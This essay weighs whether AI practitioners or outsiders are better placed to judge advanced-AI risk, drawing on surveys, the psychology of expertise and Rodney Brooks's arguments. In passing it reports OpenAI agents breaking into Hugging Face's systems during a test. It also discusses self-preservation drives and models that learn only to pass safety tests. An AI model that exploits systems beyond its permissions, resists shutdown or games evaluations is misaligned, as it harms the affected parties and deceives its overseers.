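# Are people outside the AI field better or worse placed to judge the risks of advanced AI?

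## What is the dispute about who should judge AI risk?

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists whose estimates span almost the whole range. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Readers who cannot check the arguments themselves have to decide whose judgement to trust, and people disagree about that almost as sharply as about the risk.

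Some argue that most people who fear AI do not work in it and so misjudge it. *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) quotes an interview in which Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, said that Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees "don't work in AI themselves". Ford (2018) likewise wrote in *Architects of Intelligence* that none of the very prominent public figures who had spoken about the danger was an AI expert. On this view, people who work with AI systems every day see how narrow and fragile the systems are, and newspaper readers never do.

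The opposite claim is that people who work in AI have too much at stake to judge it fairly. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns in public. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes the same charge against individuals, citing Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it.

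People who warn about AI and people who doubt the warnings have accused each other of both ignorance and self-interest. Elon Musk, who warns about AI, responded to the psychologist Steven Pinker's doubts by saying that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow and general AI (Schilling, *Elon Musk fires back at Steven Pinker over AI*). ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026. Critics replied that the warnings were good for business. The Croatian newspaper 24sata, summarising a Guardian analysis in *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, pointed out that Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing and gained from making its products look momentous. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered that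 researchers with no tie to the companies are just as concerned.

### Knowledge and independence

A practitioner is someone who researches or builds AI systems, or robots that use them, for a living. A non-practitioner, or outsider, judges AI risk without having worked in AI research or engineering. Practitioners gain field expertise from their work. Safety expertise is knowledge of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Someone can have plenty of field expertise but very little safety expertise. A survey by Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew various terms, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Much of the argument about AI risk starts from that idea, yet 63% of respondents had either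 never heard of the term or only heard of it.

People also differ in their access to private information, regardless of skill. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. A professor with thirty years in machine learning may know less about an unreleased model than a new hire at the company that trained it.

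Independence means having no income, career, reputation or loyalty at stake in the answer. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict of interest even if she rules fairly. Money is the easiest stake to see, but a person's identity can also be at stake. Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the deep learning methods behind most current AI, came to worry about catastrophe late in his career. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained how hard the question is for people who have built an identity around the belief that their work does good.

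A person judging AI risk may have expertise, independence, both, or neither. Rodney Brooks has expertise in the field but also a stake in it. His MIT CSAIL biography, *Rodney Brooks*, lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer of the robotics company Robust AI.

Jacob Coxon comes closer to having both knowledge and independence. He spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* recounts that he left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his stock there would have vested, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. But he is only partly independent. He still holds OpenAI stock, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, and the newsletter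 Big Technology argues in *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* that speaking out can itself make a good career, with book deals and podcast appearances.

Hawking was a physicist who neither built AI nor earned his living from it, so he was independent of the field but not an expert in it. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, is in roughly the same position and reached the opposite conclusion about the danger.

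In 2017, Elon Musk had a stake in AI because he ran Tesla, whose cars depended on it for their self-driving system. By Ford's account, he had no real expertise. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, may have been in a similar position, though the evidence for that comes from Musk, a rival. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) reported that Zuckerberg had called people who fear AI "pretty irresponsible" and that Musk had called Zuckerberg's understanding "limited". People in similar positions thus disagree about the danger, so someone's position is a poor guide to what they will conclude, though it suggests which mistakes to look for.

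### Yampolskiy's classification of sceptics

In this debate, a sceptic is someone who thinks the large-scale risks of advanced AI are overstated. Yampolskiy grouped sceptics by what he thought caused their error, and most of his categories concern either their knowledge or their independence.

Yampolskiy's "non-experts" comment without training in AI safety. He argues that people listen to oncologists about cancer and ignore business executives, yet readily consider the opinions of web developers and psychologists in this debate. His "wrong experts" are accomplished AI researchers who have not studied safety. He compares them to someone who knows all about cement, which does not make that person an expert on where to put the emergency exits. "Professional skeptics", such as Shermer, question things by vocation. Other sceptics do not know the literature, and a related group has met only weak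 versions of the arguments and rejects those. The last class has a conflict of interest, and Yampolskiy compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

Yampolskiy, himself a safety researcher, regards the sceptics as mistaken. He compares the more extreme of them to climate change deniers and devotes a section to ways of reducing their number. He also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced, which leaves almost no room in his scheme for someone who has understood the arguments and disagrees.

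Nearly every class of skeptic has a counterpart among those who warn about AI. Yampolskiy concedes that non-experts speak up on both sides. The charge of being the wrong kind of expert also has some support, since the handful of safety researchers in Field's sample knew less about standard machine-learning concepts than their colleagues did. Staff at an institute that depends on donations from people who fear AI have a reason to keep finding danger, much as Shermer has a professional reason to keep doubting it. The critics of September 2026 also accused Anthropic of having a conflict of interest.

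Some of Yampolskiy's replies weaken his scheme. When critics complain that safety researchers do not write code, he answers that nobody needs to work in a wet laboratory to understand the danger of biological weapons. That is a fair answer, but any well-read outsider could give it, including those whose opinions he wants to discount for lack of formal training. He also defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But when sceptics claim that most AI researchers are unworried, he disputes the claim and adds that a majority would be irrelevant anyway, because votes do not settle facts.

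In the follow-up survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are more careful about motives. They say they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has a hidden agenda. They also reject the suggestion that safety research is a "scheme" to collect money, arguing that humanity would be better off for having looked into the problem even if it proved easier than expected. That is a decent reason to pay for the research, but it does not show that being paid has no effect on what researchers find.

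Sorting people into experts and non-experts on AI risk is also hard because AI risk covers more than one subject.

### Five questions

Anyone who gives an overall judgement of AI risk has answered, at least tacitly, most of these:

1. What will AI systems be able to do, and when?
2. Would they act harmfully?
3. Could people stop them?
4. How would firms and governments respond?
5. How much risk is acceptable?

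Expertise in AI is most directly relevant to predicting what systems will be able to do. Practitioners know how the systems learn and where they fail, and company staff see results before anyone else. When those capabilities arrive also depends on investment, chips and electricity, which an economist may know more about. Long experience in the field doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Bengio began his research career in 1986 and for most of it thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

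Judging whether advanced AI systems would act harmfully takes safety expertise, and part of the dispute over it is quite abstract. LeCun, quoted by Yampolskiy, argues that humans evolved the drive to seek resources and influence, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Yampolskiy replies that such drives appear anyway, for game-theoretic and economic reasons, because they help achieve almost any goal. Knowing how to train neural networks is not enough to tell which of them is right.

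Evidence from real systems now also bears on the question. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) coordinated to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to reach a goal in a test. According to 24sata's summary, researchers later found that OpenAI had switched off the model's safety mechanisms and given it impossible tasks. A person has to understand how the test worked to say what the incident implies for ordinary use.

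Harm can also come from people who use AI, and judging that risk may require knowledge from well outside computing. *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worries that tools which help scientists plan experiments could also reduce the time and expertise needed to develop a dangerous pathogen. A machine-learning engineer is poorly placed to judge which steps in that work are hard.

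Whether people could stop an AI system that misbehaved is largely a question for specialists in computer security and for engineers who keep hazardous machinery under control. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Yampolskiy responds by pointing to computer viruses, which nobody can simply switch off. Mediafax cites the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, because defences take time to adapt. It also cites Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, who fears catastrophic failures if operators bring AI models into nuclear systems. In the same piece, she complains that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, so someone can be deeply concerned about one danger and doubtful about another.

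How firms and governments will respond to AI is a question for economics, law, political science and history. In September 2026 Donald Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as a fraud, while the British minister Louise Haigh said that governments must heed the experts. Knowledge of machine learning does not help to predict which view will prevail. Practitioners can describe what happens inside their companies, but their fears often go beyond what they have seen. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what would happen as the pressure to win increased. That is a prediction about how companies behave under competition, which economists have studied in many other industries. Bengio himself writes that judging the future of AI calls for reasoning closer to the social sciences than to the controlled experiments his colleagues are used to.

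A small calculation shows how much can depend on a question outside a person's competence. Suppose someone puts the chance that very powerful systems arrive at 80%, the chance that they would then act harmfully at 30%, the chance that their operators could not stop them at 50%, and the chance that governments and firms would also fail to contain the damage at 50%. Multiplied together, these give 6%. If a colleague agrees on everything except the second figure, and puts it at 3%, the result is 0.6%. The two may have identical field expertise and still differ tenfold. (The numbers are invented, and real estimates are messier, since there is more than one route to disaster.)

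Whether an estimated risk of 6% is too high depends on what the benefits are worth, who would enjoy them, who would bear the danger, and how much weight the interests of future generations deserve. Technical knowledge can inform that decision, but no experiment measures how much danger people ought to accept. Field asked respondents when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible", and he found little consensus within or between professional groups.

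Bengio gives an example from the early days of nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take every precaution. Better physics could have changed the 10% estimate without settling which kind of caution to prefer. Yampolskiy describes an even starker disagreement over values. Some people, including the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, accept that superintelligent machines might replace humanity and think we should make room for them.

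## Does skill in building AI carry over to judging its dangers?

### What people learn by doing the work

People who do a job for years learn things they cannot easily put into words, which psychologists call tacit knowledge. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but detailed interviews about particular cases brought out the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

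AI researchers pick up knowledge of this kind too. Someone who has trained many neural networks may sense that a training run is going wrong, or that a test score is too good to be true, before they can say why. Practitioners also remember failed experiments that nobody published. Someone who reads only the published papers gets a more favorable picture of how well the methods work.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied how much of a field's expertise an outsider can acquire. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. Collins, who was not a physicist, spent years talking with physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered written questions about the subject, and most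 of the specialists who read the answers could not tell which were his. He reached that level through those conversations, and could not have done so by reading alone.

By this account, a policy researcher who talks to AI engineers every week can learn to follow their arguments and notice when one is bluffing, but she still could not judge from experience whether a proposed experiment will work. Both kinds of expertise concern building AI, however, and someone could have either without knowing much about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

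### When experience makes for good judgement

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly professionals' intuitions can fail. He and Klein, who had long studied how well fire commanders make decisions under pressure, expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues to what will happen next, and the expert has had a chance to learn those clues through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback.

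Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. A burning building tends to give some warning before it collapses, and a commander who misreads the signs soon finds out. Stock traders do not meet them, because if traders could predict a share's price from public information, the current price would already reflect it. Neither do long-range political forecasters. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers.

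People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

Kahneman and Klein warn that a professional may be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors can be good at checking money owed to a firm and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals often cannot tell where their skill ends, and feeling confident does not mean they are still within its limits. Kahneman and Klein think engineers and weather forecasters are better than most at declining questions outside their competence,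 because they learn of their mistakes quickly.

The five questions behind a judgement of AI risk meet these conditions to different degrees. Practitioners are best placed on the question of what AI systems will be able to do. When a training run finishes, researchers test the model and find out whether they guessed its abilities correctly. Someone who has done this dozens of times may have a good feel for what the next few months will bring. Nobody has had similar practice at predicting AI ten years ahead, because each prediction takes ten years to check.

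Researchers can also learn quickly how existing systems misbehave, since they can run the same test thousands of times, but they have had no practice with systems far more capable than any that exist. The feedback may mislead them too. Like the physician, developers who keep training a model until it passes a safety test help produce the sign they are looking for. The model may pass because it has become safe, or only because it has learned to behave well in situations that resemble the test.

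Computer security specialists judging whether people could stop a dangerous AI system can draw on long experience of shutting out human attackers, though an intruder can go unnoticed for months. But an AI system better at hacking than they are would be new to them. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who knew a great deal about fires but had never had the chance to learn about the one they met in a skyscraper, where the heat shielding around the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged.

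Predicting how firms and governments will respond partly requires long-range political forecasting, which Kahneman and Klein regard as close to impossible. A political scientist knows more of the precedents than an engineer does, but neither should rely on instinct about what governments will do in 2040. The two conditions for trusting intuition do not apply at all to the question of how much risk is acceptable, because no later event could show that someone had cared too much or too little about a one-in-a-hundred danger.

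Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A careful argument can be sound even where nobody has reliable intuitions. So when a veteran engineer says that catastrophe feels far-fetched, or a safety researcher says that it feels inevitable, it makes sense to ask for the argument. Simple statistical formulas often outperform experts when the clues are weak, but building one requires a large set of similar past cases, and there are no past AI catastrophes.

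### Experts outside their own field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) examines experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no such benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

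Ballantyne defines an expert in a field as someone who has enough of its evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls questions that require evidence or skills from several fields "hybridized". His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers have all studied. AI risk is also a hybridized question. Machine-learning engineers who declare the danger negligible and safety researchers who declare it nearly certain are both making judgments about computer security, economics and politics, which are outside their expertise.

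Ballantyne thinks experts who realise that they are trespassing should usually become less confident. They can also learn the other field, stick to the part of the question they know about, or make a conditional claim. For example, an engineer might say that a particular kind of accident will follow if companies let AI agents install their own software, and leave others to judge whether companies will allow that.

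Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing useful to contribute, which is fair to say of astrology. Some practitioners think much the same of AI safety. One respondent to Field's survey, asked what was wrong with a short text about AI, wrote that it contained "no evidence", only dramatic storytelling. Ballantyne's answer to this excuse is that calling an unfamiliar field worthless is much easier than being right about it. Another excuse is that the trespasser's own evidence already settles the matter. Ballantyne asks why, in that case, informed people are still arguing.

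The remaining excuse, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common, is that the expert's skills carry over. He describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. The experimenters explained to one group how light bends as it enters water. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Their skill carried over because they had learned a principle that held at both depths. But Ballantyne reads the wider research as showing that attempts to transfer skills between fields run into obstacles, and that people often believe they have succeeded when they have not. Sceptics and safety researchers disagree, in part, about whether AI has a comparable principle that holds for both today's systems and far more capable ones.

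Ballantyne's case rests on philosophical argument, a handful of well-known examples and other people's psychological experiments. He does not count how often trespassers turn out to be right, and Pauling is memorable because he was so wrong. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) reports some data about ordinary people. The people who dismissed scientists' opinions were overwhelmingly those who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method, while people who understood the method were more trusting. This suggests people who know little about a field also underrate it, but it does not show that accomplished scientists make the same mistake about each other's fields.

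Other philosophers are more lenient. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that people with relevant skills and evidence more often have a good excuse for trespassing than most philosophers have recognised, provided they know whom to take seriously in the other field and give real weight to what those people think. On this view, an engineer may reasonably reject safety researchers' best arguments after working through them, but not after only hearing them summarised on television.

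### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) proposes that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are those one step away from the technical work, who use the technology or have committed their organisation to it. In this pattern, the people who produce the technical knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they know its weak points. Uncertainty is also higher among people who distrust the technology or favour a rival. The name refers to the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

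MacKenzie's evidence comes from case studies, especially his history of how engineers, officials and politicians argued over the accuracy of nuclear missiles. A post on a reading group's blog, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), summarises one episode. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964, had long doubted missiles and made their supposed accuracy a campaign issue. His doubts came from well outside the laboratory and served a political purpose, but they had some basis, because nobody had tested the missiles rigorously. MacKenzie calls his graph schematic. It illustrates a pattern he believes he has seen, not measured data.

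Myanna Lahsen tested the idea on climate science by observing and interviewing people who build computer climate models and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. She found that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting flaws in their own models. She also had trouble telling producers from users, because work on these models goes on at many sites.

The same trouble arises in AI, where an engineer who gives another company's language model a little more training and sells it to hospitals is both a producer and a user. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, such engineers will be surer of the technology than the researchers who trained the original model. But his pattern concerns confidence that a technology works, and someone who doubts that AI works well could conclude either that it is too unreliable to threaten anyone or that it is too unreliable to control.

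### What a survey of AI experts found

Field asked practitioners what they knew about AI safety and what they believed. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

Four of the terms came from the study of AI safety. The "alignment problem" is the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with different final goals may pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems and a system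 built to run a warehouse would each achieve more if nobody switched it off and if it had more computing power, so a sufficiently capable system with either goal might try to keep itself running.

The experts surveyed knew less about safety than about machine learning, but many also had gaps in their own subject. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But 43% did not know empirical risk minimization, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Field classed this term as about as specialised as instrumental convergence.

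His abstract makes the gap look larger by saying that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. His table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the 63% in the two lowest categories had heard of it too.

Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and the answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster expected future AI systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could simply turn them off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. They wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

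The table gives the average answers on six of the statements, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
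| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were much less likely than academics or industry staff to call the risks overstated. All three groups gave similar answers about self-preservation, but they disagreed far more about whether people could turn the systems off and whether current methods lead to AGI. An academic could accept that AI will one day develop a drive for self-preservation and still think that the day is distant or that engineers will be able to handle it.

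Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. This is consistent with his finding that 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which means that one statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

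Knowing a term is also only a rough measure of whether someone has thought about the idea. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive towards self-preservation, the core of instrumental convergence, although most of them barely knew that term.

Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten of 111 people. Probably only seven of them answered this part, because their average on each of the nine statements is a whole number of sevenths. If one of those seven had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey and to which Field belonged. The group is too small and too concentrated in one programme to represent the whole profession. Field acknowledges that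 the sample was small and that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

Even a much larger survey of this kind could not establish cause and effect. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about the danger, and so pick up the vocabulary, than people who think the danger is remote. People who join the safety community may also absorb its terms and its conclusions together.

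Part of the survey tested whether information changes minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read. Three of the passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the comparison text was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern about AI rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is little time to change someone's mind, and 24 of the 111 respondents dropped out before the final third of the survey. Still, if sceptics were mainly unaware of the arguments, Russell's good, short statement of them might have had more effect.

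Several of the sceptical comments also raised real objections, which shows that the respondents had thought about the question, though they may be wrong. One argued that language models lack motivations and goals of their own. Another complained that the text they read simply extrapolated a technological trend, when such trends often level off.

Larger surveys show how divided AI researchers are. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts of thousands of researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. A team at University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says their answers suggest they are not concerned about this threat. Both findings can be true, since most respondents to the AI Impacts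 survey put the chance at 10% or lower.

### Do safety researchers need to write code?

Some practitioners think that people who do not write code are unqualified to judge AI risk. This view has some merit, because a person who has never trained a model may not know which faults engineers can fix in an afternoon and which they have been unable to fix for years. She may also mistake a simplified model in a theoretical paper for a description of a real system. The safety researchers in Field's sample were somewhat less familiar with machine-learning terms than other respondents, particularly with Markov random fields, a way of representing how variables depend on one another.

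Yampolskiy replies that nobody needs to work in a wet laboratory to understand the danger of biological weapons. He is right, but someone who warns about these weapons still has to learn from people who have done the laboratory work, or she will misjudge what is difficult. In Collins and Evans's terms, she can do without contributory expertise, the ability to do the work herself, if she has acquired interactional expertise by spending time with practitioners. A safety researcher who shares an office with engineers has a good chance of acquiring it, unlike one who reads only essays by other safety researchers.

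The objection also misdescribes many of the people critics aim it at. Plenty of safety researchers run experiments on AI models for a living, and Field required everyone in his survey, including the safety researchers, to have graduate coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience in it.

Field quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes two approaches to AI safety. An engineering approach starts with problems in existing systems and asks which of them will get worse. A philosophical approach asks what very advanced systems would be like and uses thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. People who write code have an obvious advantage in the engineering approach. Their advantage is smaller when the subject is a system nobody has built, because they have no experience of it either.

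It makes more sense to ask what experience a particular claim requires than to let only people who train models say how models behave. A safety researcher who has never written code deserves some suspicion when she says how hard a certain fault will be to fix, but much less when she discusses how competition might push companies to skip tests. Critics who insist on hands-on experience would, by the same standard, have to stop most engineers from predicting how governments will regulate AI, because most engineers have never worked in government.

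### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The most accomplished builders of AI disagree sharply about its dangers, which suggests that skill in building it is not enough to judge them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 LeCun put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%. Field notes that Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation, and he cites an article on managing extreme AI risks that they published in Science in 2024. Their co-authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Kahneman, so the warning did not come from computer scientists alone.

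All three understand neural networks, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain this split. It can't explain Bengio's change of mind either, because when he shortened his forecast for human-level AI in 2023, he had much the same skills as the year before. LeCun knew about ChatGPT and GPT-4 too and was not alarmed. He doubts that machines would acquire drives that nobody built into them, and none of the three has worked with a machine capable enough to settle that question.

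Three people are far too few to represent the field, so the fact that Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun is only weak evidence for their view. LeCun's estimate is hard to reconcile with Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, so at least one of the people who know deep learning best has probably misjudged how dangerous it is.

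## How far does a career roboticist's experience reach?

Unlike Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who are known for neural networks, Rodney Brooks built his reputation on robots. He began graduate work in AI in January 1976. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he joined the MIT faculty in 1984, directed its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and then ran CSAIL, MIT's larger computer science laboratory, until 2007. He also started several companies, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner; Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots; and Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots.

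Brooks has also published dated predictions, which most experts avoid doing. He made them on 1 January 2018, about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Readers can therefore check where his experience has and hasn't helped him.

### Why Brooks thinks the fear is misplaced

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay for Rethink Robotics' website that Robohub republished, Brooks answered people who feared malevolent AI, meaning a machine that wants to harm humans. Deep learning had recently made programs much better at tasks such as telling whether a picture contains a cat. But he pointed out that such a program does not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it does not want anything. A machine that set out to hurt people would need intentions of its own, enough understanding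 of people to outwit them, and hands or tools better than theirs.

Brooks thought malevolent AI would most likely take centuries, and that with spectacular luck the next thirty years might bring AI with the intentions of a lizard. His own Roomba showed how much work remained. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles over the spot until the rattling fades. It has no concept of people as the source of the dirt, or of people at all, and it treats a person like any other obstacle. Brooks compared the work ahead with the history of flight. Engineers had been building winged aircraft for over a century before they got one to land on a branch, and faster computers alone would not have been enough.

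This is a good argument against fearing a machine that hates people, but a weaker one against fearing a program that does damage while pursuing a goal somebody gave it. OpenAI's agents did such damage in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, though they had no physical bodies and showed no apparent malice.

Brooks's timescale is also less well supported than the rest of his essay. He cites a study of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', and concludes that people are just guessing. If so, his own estimate of "centuries" is also a guess. One commenter in a forum thread about the essay, *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, agreed with most of it but would not dismiss the chance of an unexpected breakthrough within 25 years.

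By July 2017 Elon Musk was calling for AI regulation. Brooks said at a robotics event at MIT that the people who were worried did not work in AI, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. He thought this mattered because "we know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level." Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, and Tye Brady, the chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, also thought the alarm was overdone.

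All three men worked on machines that have to function in homes, in warehouses or on roads, where an impressive demonstration may come many years before a reliable product. That experience is useful for judging claims that robots will soon be everywhere, but less so for judging whether an AI system could be dangerous before it is reliable enough to sell.

Brooks (2017) described mistakes he thought people were making when they predicted the future of AI. One was to infer competence from performance. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park can also tell you roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption but answer neither question. People who heard about the caption assumed that the program could answer such questions too.

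Brooks was right about the programs of 2017, but his examples are out of date. Current language models that accept images can caption the photograph and answer the questions. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By January 2026 he credited coding assistants with real progress, though in what he called a narrow field. Brooks does not draw this conclusion, but if a machine's abilities do not go together the way a person's do, then its failure at one task is as poor a guide to its other abilities as its success would be.

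He also objected to people who expected AI to improve exponentially, as computer chips had. When he ran CSAIL, he used to show sponsors how much iPod storage about $400 could buy. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod in 2017 would have held 160,000 gigabytes. The best one held 128, because customers could already carry all the music they owned. He argued that progress in AI does not even have a physical process like the shrinking of transistors behind it. Deep learning took thirty years to develop, and nobody saw it coming. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of smooth progress, as well as anyone who is sure that the next breakthrough is far off.

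Part of the essay deals with the danger of misaligned goals. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips converts everything within reach into them. Brooks thought such a program could never exist, because one clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Safety researchers can accept that it would understand, but they worry that it might carry on anyway, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop. Brooks's work cannot settle whether it would, since he has never built a robot that understood people well enough to knowingly disregard their wishes.

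He has a better reply to the idea that such machines would take the world by surprise. He wrote that merely belligerent machines would come long before a murderous superintelligence, and grumpy ones before those, so people would have plenty of time to adapt. This is reassuring if weaker systems show the same faults as stronger ones and people respond to what they see.

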